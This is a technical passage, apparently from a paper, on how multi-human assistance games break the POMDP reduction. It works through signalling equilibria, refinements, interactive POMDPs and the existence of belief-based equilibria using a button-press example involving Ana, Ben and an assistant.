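The translation between the game and the POMDP still works. A coordinator that copies everyone's policies reproduces the probability of every history, and with it each human's expected reward. But a plan now has N totals instead of one. Ana and Ben's expected rewards depend on when the assistant chooses X:

| Assistant chooses X | Ana | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0 | 2 | 2 |
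| only if Ana's wish is strong | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| only if Ana's wish is weak | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| always | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 |

Choosing X only for a weak wish is worse for both Ana and Ben than choosing it only for a strong one. The other three plans, and the lotteries between neighbouring ones, make up the Pareto frontier, where neither person can do better without the other doing worse. Ana wants the assistant always to choose X, while Ben wants it never to. A POMDP needs a single reward to maximise, so no joint policy is optimal until someone specifies that reward.

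The social welfare function W gives the coordinator a single reward to maximize, so the coordinator has a well-defined POMDP again. It is the same POMDP as in a game where all the humans receive W. The best plan depends on the choice of W. If W counted Ben's reward more than twice as much as Ana's, the best plan would be never to choose X.

With divergent payoffs, the proof fails at the step where the humans must follow their rules, because W gives them no reason to. In a common-payoff game they have a reason, since the best joint policy already maximises the payoff they share and nobody can gain by departing from it. Here the coordinator's plan maximises the sum of the rewards, but Ana maximises her own. When she departs from the plan, her expected reward rises from 1.2 to 1.9 and the sum falls from 2.6 to 1.9.

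The argument still holds for the assistant, whose payoff is the sum. If it could raise the sum by changing its own policy alone, the coordinator would already have made that change. So if anyone has a reason to abandon a first-best plan, it is one of the humans.

Nayyar and colleagues describe their coordinated system as a coordinator and n "passive controllers", which apply whatever rules they receive. An engineer who builds all the controllers can make them passive, but nobody can program Ana, so the reduction depends on her payoff giving her a reason to comply.

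Ana can disagree with Ben and still comply. Suppose she got −1 from X instead of 1 when her wish was weak. She and Ben would still want different things when her wish was strong, but she would no longer want to press when it was weak. The coordinator's plan would still yield 2.6, and she would now follow it. The plan fails only if someone prefers the outcome of departing from it, which is a narrower condition than having different rewards.

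The failure doesn't require private information either. Garrido-Merchán works through a standard traffic example in which drivers choose between two roads. One has a fixed cost of 1 per driver, and the other has a cost per driver equal to the fraction of traffic that uses it. A planner would send half the drivers down each road, for an average cost of 0.75. But drivers on the fixed-cost road can see that their cost is 1 while the others' is 0.5. If everyone is free to choose, they all take the variable road, and the average cost rises to 1. Ana disobeys by pretending that her wish is strong, whereas these drivers have no private information to misrepresent and disobey openly.

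Working backwards from later states to earlier ones runs into the same trouble in games where everybody sees the state. Garrido-Merchán gives an example of a state in which two agents have two options each. The first agent gets 9 if both choose their first option and nothing otherwise, while the second agent gets 9 in all the other cases. Taking the maximum, as in an MDP, would value the state at 9 for the first agent. But the second agent would switch options to avoid that outcome, and the first agent gets 0 in both of the equilibria that don't involve randomising. Garrido-Merchán also lists which games of this kind have a sound reduction to a single-agent problem. The entry for rewards with no special structure is "None; existence only", meaning that an equilibrium exists but no single-agent problem is guaranteed to find it.

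### One coordinator becomes several

In the same year as the team result, *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues, 2012) replaced the coordinator with one "virtual player" per controller for the case where each controller has its own cost function. Each virtual player sees only the public information and chooses decision rules for its controller to reduce that controller's cost. Any change a virtual player could make corresponds to a change its controller could make, and vice versa, so the equilibria of the virtual players' game match those of the original game exactly.

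Virtual players can therefore still choose rules based on public information. But because Ana and the assistant each have their own virtual player, the result is again a game, and solving it means finding rules that are best responses to each other.

The same paper explains why a further step that works for teams cannot turn this game back into a planning problem. For a team, the method first assumes that the virtual players can see one another's past rules, which turns their problem into one of central planning. Once the best plan is found, the assumption is no longer needed, because anyone who knows the plan can calculate which rules the others are supposed to have used.

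In a game, a plan that is an equilibrium when the assistant can see Ana's rule can stop being one when it can't. Suppose the assistant could see which rule Ana was using as well as whether she pressed. If she switched to pressing regardless of her wish, the assistant would know that a press carried no information about it. It would still believe that her wish was strong with probability 0.3 and would choose Y, so her expected reward would fall from 1.2 to 0. None of her other rules would give her more than 1.2. The coordinator's plan would be an equilibrium, and welfare would be 2.6.

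In the actual game, the assistant sees only whether Ana presses the button. If she secretly switches to pressing every time, the assistant still treats a press as a sign of a strong wish, and her expected reward rises to 1.9. The two versions give the same rewards as long as everyone follows the plan, so a team can use one in place of the other. But whether a plan is an equilibrium also depends on what happens when someone departs from it, and in that case the two versions differ. An assistant that knew Ana had switched would stop treating a press as a sign of a strong wish, so what it should believe after a press depends on the rule it expects her to use.

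### What the POMDP is still good for

The coordinator can copy any policies the players might use, whether or not those policies form an equilibrium. Its best plan must therefore yield at least as much welfare as the players achieve on their own. If V* is the value of the coordinator's POMDP with W as its reward, then

J^R(π) ≤ V* for every list of policies π.

Randomised policies can't exceed the bound either, because their expected welfare is an average over deterministic policies, and an average can't exceed its largest term. The bound doesn't depend on the humans being rational or honest, or on their understanding what the assistant is doing. In Ana and Ben's game, no behaviour can bring expected welfare above 2.6. Players in equilibrium reach the bound only if one of the coordinator's best plans is incentive-compatible.

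Even with one human, the POMDP's value is only an upper bound, because a real human and robot with different conventions may fall short of it. Both would then gain from clearing up the misunderstanding. But when Ana presses the button despite having only a weak wish, she gains from the shortfall, so explaining the plan to her more carefully would not help.

The bound also depends on what the players can do. Giving a coordinator another option can never lower the bound, since the coordinator can ignore it, but the same option can leave self-interested people worse off. A higher bound is therefore no evidence that people will do better. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with Braess's paradox. Drivers split evenly between two routes, and each has a travel time of 1.5. When a free link is added between the routes, every driver has reason to use it and travel times rise to 2, although the best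 a planner could achieve is still 1.5. Similarly, Ana's button raises the bound from 2 to 2.6, but if the assistant takes every press at face value, actual welfare falls to 1.9.

With a billion combinations of rules at every step, V* may be too hard to compute. Letting the planner see everyone's type gives a looser bound that is much easier to compute. Each combination of types then becomes an ordinary MDP, so three humans with five types each require 125 MDPs and no beliefs. The average value of these MDPs, weighted by the probability of each combination, is at least V*, because a planner can always ignore extra information. For Ana and Ben, both bounds are 2.6, since a single press conveys everything she knows. For the two rescuers, the looser bound is 6, but the best they can achieve is 0.

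## Why the assistant's beliefs come to depend on strategy

Whether it serves one human or several, the assistant needs to know a human's decision rule to interpret her action. When everyone shares a payoff, the coordinator supplies a rule that she has a reason to follow, so the assistant can treat the rule as known, like the accuracy of a sensor.

When payoffs diverge, Ana has to choose her rule herself. Her best choice depends on what the assistant will conclude when she presses the button, which in turn depends on the rule it expects her to use. Anyone analysing the game therefore has to solve for strategy and belief together, and may find more than one solution.

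### A button with a price

Now suppose pressing the button lowers Ana's reward by 1.5, and this reduction also counts in the sum the assistant maximises. The rest of the game stays the same, so the assistant still starts with a probability of 0.3 that her wish is strong and should still choose X only if that probability rises above 1/3.

Suppose first that the assistant expects Ana to press only if her wish is strong. If she presses, its probability that her wish is strong rises to 1 and it chooses X. If she doesn't, that probability falls to 0 and it chooses Y. With a strong wish, Ana gets 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 by pressing and 0 otherwise, so she presses. With a weak wish, she would get 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 by pressing, so she doesn't. The assistant's expectation is therefore correct, and expected welfare, after subtracting the 1.5 when Ana presses, is 0.3 × 2.5 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.15. A coordinator could do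 no better with the same button, so the first-best plan is now incentive-compatible.

The assistant might instead expect Ana never to press. A press then has probability 0, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the assistant should believe after one. If it treats a press as an accident that reveals nothing, the probability stays at 0.3 and the assistant chooses Y. Pressing would reduce Ana's reward by 1.5 without changing the assistant's choice, so she never presses, whatever she wants. The assistant's expectation is again correct, and welfare is 2.

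After the same press, with the same prior and payoffs, the assistant should assign a probability of 1 in one equilibrium and 0.3 in the other. Each probability is correct given how Ana plays in that equilibrium. More accurate observation wouldn't help the assistant choose between them, since it already sees the button perfectly.

The single-human game could also have several conventions, such as pausing or adding bread to ask for a sandwich, but both players would rank them the same way because they receive the same reward. In the game with Ana and Ben, Ana expects 0.75 in the first equilibrium and 0 in the second, while Ben expects 1.4 in the first and 2 in the second. They would therefore also disagree beforehand about how the assistant should read the button.

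### What refinements can settle

Game theorists often try to choose between equilibria with refinements, which restrict what players may believe after an unexpected move. One of the best known, the intuitive criterion, rules out any type that could not get more from the move than it gets in the equilibrium, even if the others responded as favourably as they reasonably might.

When a press reduces Ana's payoff by 1.5, the criterion rules out the equilibrium without presses and leaves the one worth 2.15. Ana gets 0 in the equilibrium without presses. If her wish is weak, pressing would leave her with −0.5 even if the assistant chose X, but if her wish is strong, pressing could bring her 2.5. The assistant should therefore attribute an unexpected press to a strong wish and choose X. Given that response, Ana would press when her wish is strong.

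The result depends on the price, however:

| Price of a press | Who presses in the informative equilibrium | Its welfare | Welfare if nobody presses | Does the intuitive criterion rule out "nobody presses"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | strong Ana always, weak Ana 6/7 of the time | 1.55 | 2 | no |
| 1.5 | strong Ana only | 2.15 | 2 | yes |
| 3 | strong Ana only | 1.70 | 2 | yes |

When pressing lowers Ana's payoff by 0.5, a weak Ana would still gain 0.5 by pressing if the assistant answered with X, so the criterion cannot exclude her. In the informative equilibrium, a weak Ana presses with probability 6/7, so the probability of a strong wish after a press is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6) = 1/3. At that probability, the assistant is indifferent between X and Y. It chooses X half the time, which makes a weak Ana indifferent about pressing, so her 6/7 and the assistant's 1/2 depend on each other. The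 assistant's choices yield 2 on average, as they would without a button, but Ana presses 90% of the time, which reduces welfare to 1.55.

Universal divinity, a stronger refinement, roughly attributes an unexpected action to the type that would gain from it under the wider range of responses. At a price of 0.5, a strong Ana gains from pressing if the assistant chooses X with probability above 1/8, and a weak Ana only if that probability is above 1/2, so the refinement attributes an unexpected press to a strong wish. This eliminates the equilibrium without presses and leaves only the one worth 1.55. At a price of 3, the intuitive criterion likewise eliminates the better equilibrium. This can happen because refinements test whether beliefs are reasonable without comparing the outcomes they lead to.

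The intuitive criterion also assumes that an unexpected press is deliberate. If Ana sometimes presses by accident, equally often whatever her wish, a press leaves the probability of a strong wish at 0.3. But if accidents were even slightly more frequent with a strong wish, more than 7/6 times as frequent as with a weak one, a press would raise that probability above 1/3 and the assistant should choose X.

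*A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games* (Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos, 2015) mentions both refinements as examples of the many rules that could govern beliefs after an event of probability zero, and adds that a different rule would give a different set of equilibria. A designer could build one of these rules into the assistant, but that rule would guide Ana's behaviour only if she knew which one the assistant used.

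### Games where beliefs do not depend on strategies

The circularity disappears if the players' actions lead to the same belief whatever decision rules produced them. In the paper that introduced virtual players, Nayyar and colleagues show how to solve such games by backward induction. The virtual players all see the same public information, so the game between them has symmetric information even though the original game doesn't.

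The method starts at the last step, where it treats each possible public belief as the prior of a one-step game. Each player sees his private information and chooses an action to minimise his expected cost. His expected cost at an equilibrium of this game becomes his value for that belief. At the step before, each player's cost is the immediate cost plus his value for the belief that will follow. The method repeats this calculation back to the first step.

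In the paper's worked example, two controllers learn each other's observations and actions one step late. One sees a two-valued state exactly, and the other sees it correctly with probability 2/3. After the first step, only three public beliefs can arise, so three small games at each later step cover all possible histories.

The method requires what Nayyar and colleagues call "strategy independence of beliefs": whenever two sets of strategies both give a public history positive probability, they lead to the same belief after that history about the state and everyone's private information. Nayyar and colleagues describe this as the "most restrictive assumption" in their analysis. Gupta, Nayyar and colleagues (2014), in *Common Information Based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information*, extend the method to linear systems with Gaussian noise and call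 the same assumption "crucial".

The assumption holds when all observations and actions become public after one step, because nobody then has to infer an observation from the action it led to. Nayyar and colleagues note that it fails for longer delays. In an assistance game, θ_i never becomes public, so the delay never ends.

A single press is enough to violate it. If Ana presses only when her wish is strong, then after a press the assistant's probability that her wish is strong is 1. If she presses whatever her wish, that probability stays at 0.3. A press has positive probability under both strategies. The same argument works for any human with at least two possible types and two available actions, because one strategy can reserve an action for a single type while another has every type take it.

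This argument doesn't depend on payoffs, so the assumption fails in the single-human game as well. The human who makes one paperclip and one staple can teach the assistant something only because it fails. A team doesn't need the assumption, because its planner can treat everyone's rules as visible, which isn't safe in a game.

Without the assumption, the public belief also no longer summarizes the past adequately. Suppose Ana secretly switches from pressing only when her wish is strong to pressing every time. After a press, someone who knew about the switch would put the probability of a strong wish at 0.3, while the assistant puts it at 1. Ana's virtual player, who sees only public information, now needs the 0.3 to calculate how likely each outcome is and the 1 to predict what the assistant will do. Nayyar and colleagues show that a virtual player's best response may in general depend on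 two such beliefs, so the backward method can no longer use one belief as its state.

Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, classify games by whose later payoffs a player's private information affects. If the information affects nobody's later payoffs, there is nothing to signal, and they place the games of Nayyar and colleagues in this class. Ana's wish affects her own reward and the assistant's, since the assistant counts her reward in the sum. Ouyang and colleagues put team problems in the same class as games like Ana's. Signalling therefore occurs whether payoffs are shared or divergent, and only the way to solve for it changes.

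### A fixed point at every belief

Ouyang et al. and Vasal et al. allow beliefs to depend on strategies and still solve the game by working backwards. A multi-principal assistance game fits the model of Ouyang et al. if its types are independent and it has finitely many steps, states, actions and types. Their model has a state that everyone sees, a private variable for each player, public actions, and payoffs that may depend on everyone's private variables, as the assistant's payoff does.

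The change from planning to equilibrium is easiest to see in the equations. Let F(b, δ, a) be the belief that follows from b when the players take actions a and everyone interprets them by the rules δ. In the single-human game, the value of a state and a belief satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation:

V(s, b) = max over (δ, a^R) of E[R(s, a; θ) + γ V(s′, F(b, δ, a))]

The coordinator chooses δ, and with it the meaning of every human action. With several humans, the rules must instead satisfy the following condition for every human i and every type θ_i:

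δ_i(θ_i) ∈ argmax over a_i of E[R_i(s, a; θ_i) + γ V_i(s′, F(b, δ, a), θ_i)]

The expectation is over the other humans' types, which have the distribution b, their actions under δ, the assistant's action and the next state. The assistant's action must satisfy the same condition, with welfare as its payoff. On the left-hand side, δ is the solution, while on the right-hand side it also determines how everyone interprets actions. If a human deviates from δ, the others still use δ to interpret what she does. The rules are a fixed point if following them is best for each player when everyone uses them to interpret behaviour. The rules may randomise if necessary, as they did at a price of 0.5.

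The δ inside F stays fixed when the human considers a new choice, so the assistant still reads a press as a strong wish. With the free button, Ana therefore gains by pressing even when her wish is weak, and the rule "press only if the wish is strong" fails the test. Vasal and colleagues contrast this with the mistake of letting the new choice alter the δ inside F as well. That would describe an assistant that immediately notices any change in Ana's strategy, and the rule would then pass.

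Once the reading is fixed, and provided the other players also keep to their rules, each player faces an MDP whose state consists of the public state, the public belief and the player's own type. Garrido-Merchán gives a similar condition for the common practice of treating other agents as part of the environment, which is exact if those agents are stationary and fails if they are learning at the same time.

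Ana doesn't have to track two beliefs here because the types are independent. If she departs from her rule, the assistant may come to hold a wrong belief about her type, but she knows her own type, and nobody learns anything about Ben from what she does. Ouyang and colleagues prove that when the other players use strategies based on the public state and beliefs, a player always has a best response of the same kind. Their model doesn't cover correlated types, such as those of neighbours with similar tastes.

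Their algorithm starts at the last step and, for every possible public belief, looks for decision rules and a way of updating beliefs. The decision rules must be an equilibrium given the updates, and the updates must follow from the decision rules by Bayes' rule where it applies. The algorithm records a value for each player and type, then moves back one step. Vasal and colleagues do much the same, then run forwards from the prior, looking up the decision rules for the current belief and updating that belief after each action.

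Ouyang and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two transmitters that share a channel. Each can store one packet, and a new one arrives with probability 0.5 at each step. If both transmit at once, neither packet gets through. Suppose the first transmitter has a packet with probability 0.5 and stays silent. If its rule was to send any packet it had, its silence means its store was empty, so it will have a packet at the next step with probability 0.5. If its rule was to wait, its silence gives no information about its store, and the probability is 0.75.

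In the equilibrium that Ouyang and colleagues compute for the final step, the second transmitter changes its behaviour when the probability that the first has a packet reaches 2/3. If the second is itself less than 2/3 likely to have a packet, it transmits any packet it has when that probability is 0.5, and waits when it is 0.75. The first transmitter's earlier rule must be a best response to this behaviour, which depends on how the second interprets the first's silence. So the two steps can't be solved with a belief update chosen in advance.

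A fixed point need not be unique. At a price of 1.5, both of Ana's equilibria solve the equations at the initial belief of 0.3. In a longer game, the choice of solution at a later belief affects the values that earlier decisions depend on. The algorithm also doesn't guarantee that a solution exists at every belief. Ouyang and colleagues prove existence only for a subclass of their games.

The equations must also specify beliefs after events of probability zero. For a type that never changes, Vasal and colleagues leave the belief where it was. Ouyang and colleagues allow any belief that the dynamics of the game don't rule out, and suggest as a simple default the belief an observer would hold if they ignored the reasons for everyone's actions. After an unexpected first press by Ana, both defaults give a probability of 0.3 that her wish is strong. If her earlier behaviour had raised that probability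 to 0.8 before she did something unexpected, the first default would leave it at 0.8, while the second would return it to 0.3.

Vasal and colleagues prove that their method finds every equilibrium in which players rely only on their current type and the public belief, though other equilibria may exist. Strategies of this kind can produce any combination of expected rewards that general strategies can, but they may not be an equilibrium. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for instance, players can use past moves that no longer affect anyone's payoff to decide whom to punish, and the threat of punishment can support outcomes that would otherwise be unstable. Gupta and colleagues also give an example of an equilibrium that their backward method misses.

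### When there is no common prior

All these methods assume that every player knows the prior distribution over types. Each player can then calculate the public belief from the prior, the public history and the equilibrium strategies, knows that the others can too, and so on. Without a common prior, each player has to form a belief about the others' beliefs.

Suppose the assistant assigns a prior probability of 0.4 to Ana's wish being strong, and she doesn't press. If she knows its prior is 0.4, she may think she doesn't need to press, since the assistant is already inclined to choose X. The assistant then learns nothing from her silence and should choose X. But if she thinks its prior is 0.3 and expects it to read a press as a strong wish, she would have pressed if her wish were strong. The assistant can then infer from her silence that her wish is weak, and should choose Y. So the assistant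 has to estimate what Ana thinks its prior is. Ana has to estimate that estimate when she decides whether to press, and this chain of estimates has no obvious end.

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) makes such beliefs part of the planning problem. In its interactive POMDP, the hidden state combines the physical state with a model of the other agent. The model can be a simple rule, such as choosing at random, or it can describe a rational agent with preferences and beliefs, including beliefs about the planner. The planner updates its belief about both the physical state and the model by predicting what the other agent has seen, how that changed the other agent's beliefs, and what the other agent would do as a result.

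A game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors illustrates the benefit of modelling another agent. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the other gives −100. An agent can listen for a reward of −1, and hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. When a second agent opens a door, the tiger is placed at random again, so earlier growls no longer indicate where it is. An ordinary POMDP can include the second agent only as noise, for example by assuming that each door opens with probability 0.1 at every step. That estimate never improves, however long the two agents interact. An agent with a model of the other can learn how the other behaves, and can use creaking doors as evidence of what the other has just done.

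Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi offer this as an alternative to equilibrium analysis. They criticise equilibria as non-unique, because there may be several with no clear way to choose between them, and as incomplete, because an equilibrium doesn't specify what an agent should do if it believes others won't play their part in it. Ana's button has both problems, since there are two equilibria at a price of 1.5, and one of them depends on how the assistant would interpret a press that should never happen.

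Beliefs about beliefs may continue without end, in which case a computer can only approach the optimal plan. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore define a version with finitely many levels. A level-0 agent treats the other agent as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical state and about which level-0 model describes the other agent. A level-2 agent has beliefs about level-1 models, and so on. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) calls these finite versions the computable counterparts of the general model. If each level contains at most M models, solving a problem with l levels takes on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs, or about 1,000 for three levels with ten models each.

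This removes the need to choose an equilibrium, but the result can depend on which lowest level the modeller chooses. At a price of 1.5, suppose the lowest-level Ana assumes that the button doesn't affect the assistant's choice. She never presses, so an assistant that models her attributes any press to chance and chooses Y. An Ana who models that assistant doesn't press either. Now suppose the lowest level is instead an assistant that treats every press as a sincere sign of what Ana wants. An Ana who models it presses only if her wish is strong, so an assistant that models her is right to choose X when she presses. The two starting points lead to the two different equilibria, and the method gives no reason to prefer either.

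However many levels are added, an agent can still fail to predict someone who reasons more deeply than its models allow. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi explain that an agent without this limitation would have to model the other agent's model of itself, which leads to an impossibility result similar to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The limitation already matters at the lowest levels. A level-1 assistant can model humans who ignore it and humans who follow a fixed habit, but not a human who chooses her actions based on what the assistant will learn from them.

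## Whether a solution still exists

The equations for several humans can have more than one solution, and nothing so far guarantees that they have any. Whether a solution exists depends on what counts as one. An optimal joint policy is a plan for everybody that no other plan beats. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing only their own strategy. A belief-based equilibrium is an equilibrium in which each player's choice depends only on the current state, the current public belief and the player's own type. The backward methods of Ouyang and colleagues and of Vasal and colleagues are designed to find belief-based equilibria. With one human, the same pair of policies can meet all three definitions, but with several humans, policies that meet one definition may fail another.

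### What a POMDP guarantees

In a POMDP with finitely many states, actions and observations, bounded rewards and a discount factor γ below 1, a planner can start with any guess about what each belief is worth and improve it in rounds. Each round replaces the guessed value of every belief with the highest expected sum, over the available actions, of the immediate reward and γ times the guessed value of the next belief. If two guesses differ by at most 10 at any belief, they differ by at most 10γ after one round, and the difference shrinks toward zero with more rounds. The procedure therefore leaves exactly one function unchanged. This function is the optimal value V*, and a planner achieves it by taking the best action at each belief.

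The planner never needs to randomise, since the average value of several actions can't exceed the value of the best one. Several policies may be optimal, but they all have the same value, V*. If no reward changes by more than ε, V* changes by at most ε/(1 − γ).

Garrido-Merchán traces nearly every difficulty of multi-agent problems to the loss of two properties that these results rely on: the planner can maximise at each state separately, and it never needs to randomise.

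### What divergent payoffs leave

Once somebody has chosen the social welfare function W, the coordinator's POMDP still has an optimal joint policy, though the humans may not follow it.

Equilibria exist for a different reason. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has an equilibrium if the players may randomise. Some games have no equilibrium otherwise. If Ana wants to press the same button as Ben, and Ben wants to press a different one, then whichever buttons they choose, one of them would do better by switching. In the only equilibrium, each picks a button at random.

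An assistance game with finitely many steps, states, types and actions is a finite game, because each strategy is a table of what to do in each situation and there are finitely many such tables. It therefore has a Nash equilibrium, in which players may choose a whole table at random. Harold Kuhn showed in 1953 that a player who forgets nothing can get the same results by randomising separately at each decision. If the game never ends, discounting makes the distant future negligible, so some sequence of equilibria from longer and longer finite versions converges to an equilibrium of the endless game.

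### A press that costs 0.5

In the game with Ana and Ben, the equilibrium without presses requires no randomisation, however much a press lowers Ana's payoff. The informative equilibrium requires randomisation when a press lowers her payoff by 0.5.

Let D be the probability that the assistant chooses X after a press minus the probability that it chooses X without one. Ana gains 4D − 0.5 by pressing if her wish is strong and D − 0.5 if it is weak. The assistant should choose X only if it assigns a probability above 1/3 to her wish being strong.

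| D | Who presses | D if the assistant responds correctly |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/8 | nobody | can stay below 1/8, since no press occurs |
| between 1/8 and 1/2 | strong Ana only | 1 |
| exactly 1/2 | strong Ana always, weak Ana as often as she likes | 1/2 only if weak Ana presses 6/7 of the time |
| above 1/2 | both | 0 or less |

If D is exactly 1/8, a strong Ana is indifferent about pressing, but any press would then reveal a strong wish and raise D to 1. So the only equilibria are the one in which nobody presses and the familiar one, in which a weak Ana presses 6/7 of the time and the assistant answers half of all presses with X.

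Ana's expected reward is then 0.45 and Ben's is 1.1, for a total of 1.55. When nobody presses, Ana gets 0 and Ben gets 2. A coordinator with the same button would have Ana press only when her preference is strong, for a total of 2.45. An assistant that could commit to ignoring the button would achieve a total of 2, but this one decides after seeing the press, when choosing X half the time is an optimal response.

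Each player randomises at the frequency that makes the other indifferent between their options, so Ana's 6/7 comes from the assistant's payoffs and the assistant's 1/2 comes from Ana's. A single decision-maker has no other player to keep indifferent, and so has no reason to randomise this way.

Equilibrium welfare can also jump when the problem changes only slightly. At any price c between 0 and 1, in the informative equilibrium the assistant responds to a press by choosing X with probability c, and welfare is 2 − 0.9c. Welfare is therefore about 1.1 just below a price of 1, but about 2.3 just above it, because a weak Ana stops pressing. At a price of exactly 1, there are informative equilibria with every level of welfare from 1.1 to 2.3. The first-best value is 2.3 at that price and changes smoothly around it.

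### More than one value

Different equilibria usually have different payoffs, so the game usually has no single value for each player. This is a problem for any method that works backwards, because it needs the value of later steps to calculate earlier ones. Suppose Ben could first pay 0.5 to disconnect Ana's button. If he expects her to press as in the informative equilibrium, he should pay, since 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 is more than the 1.1 he would get otherwise. If he expects her never to press, he shouldn't pay. The method therefore can't determine what Ben should do without first choosing an equilibrium for the rest of the game.

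Repeated games can have a very large number of equilibria. Garrido-Merchán cites the folk theorem, according to which sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player.

Some classes of games avoid this problem. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (2023) notes that if two players have exactly opposite payoffs and both see the state, every equilibrium yields the same value. Gupta and colleagues found conditions under which their linear-Gaussian games have exactly one equilibrium of the kind their backward method searches for, although other Nash equilibria may exist. The game with Ana and Ben, in which Ana and the assistant both prefer Y without a wasted press to Y with one, belongs to neither class.

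### When values don't determine a policy

In an MDP, the planner can compute each action's Q-value, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and take the action with the highest one. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) showed that this can fail when players have different payoffs, even if every player observes the full state.

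Their example has two players, here called Cleo and Dan. One player has the turn at a time and can keep it or pass it to the other. The discount factor is 3/4.

| Turn | Move | Cleo's reward | Dan's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleo's | keep | 1 | 0 |
| Cleo's | pass | 0 | 3 |
| Dan's | keep | 3 | 1 |
| Dan's | pass | 0 | 0 |

If Dan always keeps his turn, Cleo should pass hers, because she will then collect 3 at every later step. But if Cleo passes, Dan should pass too, since each pass of hers gives him 3. If Dan passes, Cleo should keep, and if she keeps, Dan should keep as well. That returns us to the first case, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

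The game has a stationary equilibrium, in which behaviour depends only on whose turn it is. Cleo passes with probability 2/3 and Dan with probability 5/12. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games* (2021) states that every finite discounted game with a visible state has an equilibrium, though it may not have a deterministic one. In Cleo and Dan's equilibrium, their values sum to 28/3, or about 9.3, from either player's turn. A planner who controlled both players would have Dan keep the turn forever, which gives a sum of 16 from Dan's turn.

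The Q-values do not determine this equilibrium. On Cleo's turn, both of her actions have a Q-value of 4. If two of her rewards rise by 0.25, so that she gets 0.25 for passing and 3.25 when Dan keeps, the equilibrium changes. Dan now passes with probability 1/2 instead of 5/12, and the value to Cleo of Dan's turn falls from 16/3 to 5, but every Q-value stays the same for both players. A method that keeps only the Q-values can't distinguish the two games, so it can't find the right policy for both. According to *Combining No-regret and Q-learning* (2019), the rewards in such games can vary over an interval in this way.

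Working backwards from a last step avoids randomisation here, but the choices never settle, however many steps remain. Cleo keeps the turn with one step left, passes it with two or three, keeps it with four, five or six, and passes it again with seven. If the choices settled, they would give a stationary deterministic equilibrium, and this game has none. Zinkevich and colleagues propose a solution that allows such cycles, the cyclic equilibrium, in which the players repeat a fixed sequence of policies. They prove that value iteration finds one in a class of games where it finds no stationary equilibrium.

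This limit applies directly to games with fixed private types and public actions. Cleo and Dan have no private information, so their game is the special case where each player has only one possible type. Adding an assistant with only one available action makes it a multi-principal assistance game.

### Equilibria that depend only on beliefs

In a finite game, Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium when players can remember the whole history. When they replace the history with a summary, whether an equilibrium still exists depends on the summary. *Information Compression in Dynamic Games* (Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis, 2024) gives a condition that guarantees one in such games. Each player must be able to update his summary step by step. As long as the others act on their own summaries, his summary must also contain as much information as his full history about his rewards and the others'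 summaries.

If everybody sees the state, the current state is such a summary. In the games that Nayyar and colleagues solve backwards, the public belief and the player's private information together form one, because past strategies don't affect the public belief. Belief-based equilibria therefore exist in those games, though they may not produce all the payoffs that other equilibria can. In an assistance game, past strategies do affect the belief, so the theorem doesn't apply.

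Ouyang and colleagues conjectured that belief-based equilibria always exist in their model. *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing* (2021) contains a counterexample, and Tang and colleagues later gave a smaller one with two moves. A sender sees a sign, plus or minus with equal probability, and either leaves it alone or flips it. The receiver sees whether she flipped it but never sees the sign, and then he names a sign. If he names the final sign, she gains 2 for a plus or 1 for a minus. She also gains a small bonus, say 0.1, if she left the sign alone. He loses whatever she gains.

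In the only equilibrium, the sender makes the final sign a plus with probability 1/3, whichever sign she started with. The receiver therefore assigns probability 1/3 to a plus whether or not she flipped, and his expected loss is 2/3 whichever sign he names. But he has to name plus about 43% of the time after a flip and 23% of the time otherwise, to offset the sender's bonus for leaving the sign alone. If he responded the same way in both cases, she would no longer be indifferent between flipping and not flipping, and would change her behaviour. A belief-based strategy must respond the same way whenever the belief is the same, so this game has no belief-based equilibrium.

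The example depends on a private state that changes during play. If the sender's type is instead the original sign, which never changes, the receiver believes that the sign was a minus with probability 1/3 after a flip and 2/3 after no flip. Because these beliefs differ, he can respond differently in the two cases, and the same behaviour becomes a belief-based equilibrium.

*Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information* (Vasal, 2020) claims a general existence proof for a model that includes the sign game. The sign game is a counterexample, so the proof contains an error. The proof considers only strategies that respond the same way to histories that lead to the same belief, and it wrongly assumes that a limit of such strategies also has this property. In the sign game, the sender's probabilities can approach 1/3 while a flip and no flip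 still lead to slightly different beliefs, so the receiver may respond with his 43% and 23%. In the limit the beliefs become equal but the responses stay different, so the limit lacks the property.

Even if the type is fixed, a solution may not exist when beliefs must stay unchanged after an unexpected move, as Vasal's definition requires. Suppose a sender's type is plus or minus with equal probability. She presses a left or right button, and a receiver then chooses X or Y. A plus sender gets 1 from X, a minus sender gets 1 from Y, and the receiver gets 1 when the sender doesn't. A plus sender loses 0.2 by pressing left, and a minus sender loses 0.2 by pressing right.

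If the receiver's probability of choosing X is more than 0.2 higher after the left button than after the right, only plus senders press left, and he should answer left with Y. If the difference is less than 0.2, only minus senders press left, and he should answer left with X and right with Y, which makes the difference 1. Neither case is consistent, so the difference must be exactly 0.2, which requires him to randomise after at least one button. He will randomise only if he believes the two types are equally likely. Since the prior is also 1/2, he must then hold the same belief after both buttons, and a receiver who acts only on his belief would respond to both in the same way, making the difference 0.

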